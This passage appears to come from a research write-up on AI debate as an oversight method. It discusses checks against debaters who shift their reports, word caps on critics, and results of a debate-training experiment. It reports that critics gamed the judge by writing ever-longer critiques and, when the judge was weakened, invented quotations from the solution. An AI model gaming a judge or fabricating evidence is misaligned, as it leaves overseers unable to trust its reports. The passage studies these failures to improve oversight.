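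13*a* > 18(1 − *a*),

or when *a* is above about 58%. It could therefore make a weak judge worse if the record is usually right.

**Checking for a consistent lean.** Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge either a single report or the average error over the last *W* rounds. In their model, this catches a persistent shift of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. A debater who shifts its reports this much wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The window must exceed 256 rounds before this guarantee covers any of the shifts that were previously safe, and a longer window gives the judge more work. A similar check on a written record would require measuring the lean of each entry, which is much harder than comparing two probabilities.

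In preliminary runs of the debate-training experiment, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers stopped this with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced by a penalty. With these limits, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic. Accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued, while accuracy without one declined.

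The researchers say the caps prevented critics from explaining subtle errors clearly, even when more detail might have helped the judge. They did not measure how many correct objections were lost as a result, and accuracy was similar under all three caps. The caps could do more harm when a flaw takes 300 words to explain.

Short speeches can still contain false claims. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, critics often invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solver helped the judge, and an exact-text check could have exposed the invented quotations. Requiring the solver to write its solutions in short numbered steps was less successful. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics,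 which is a reason to let debaters write freely and have software handle the record.
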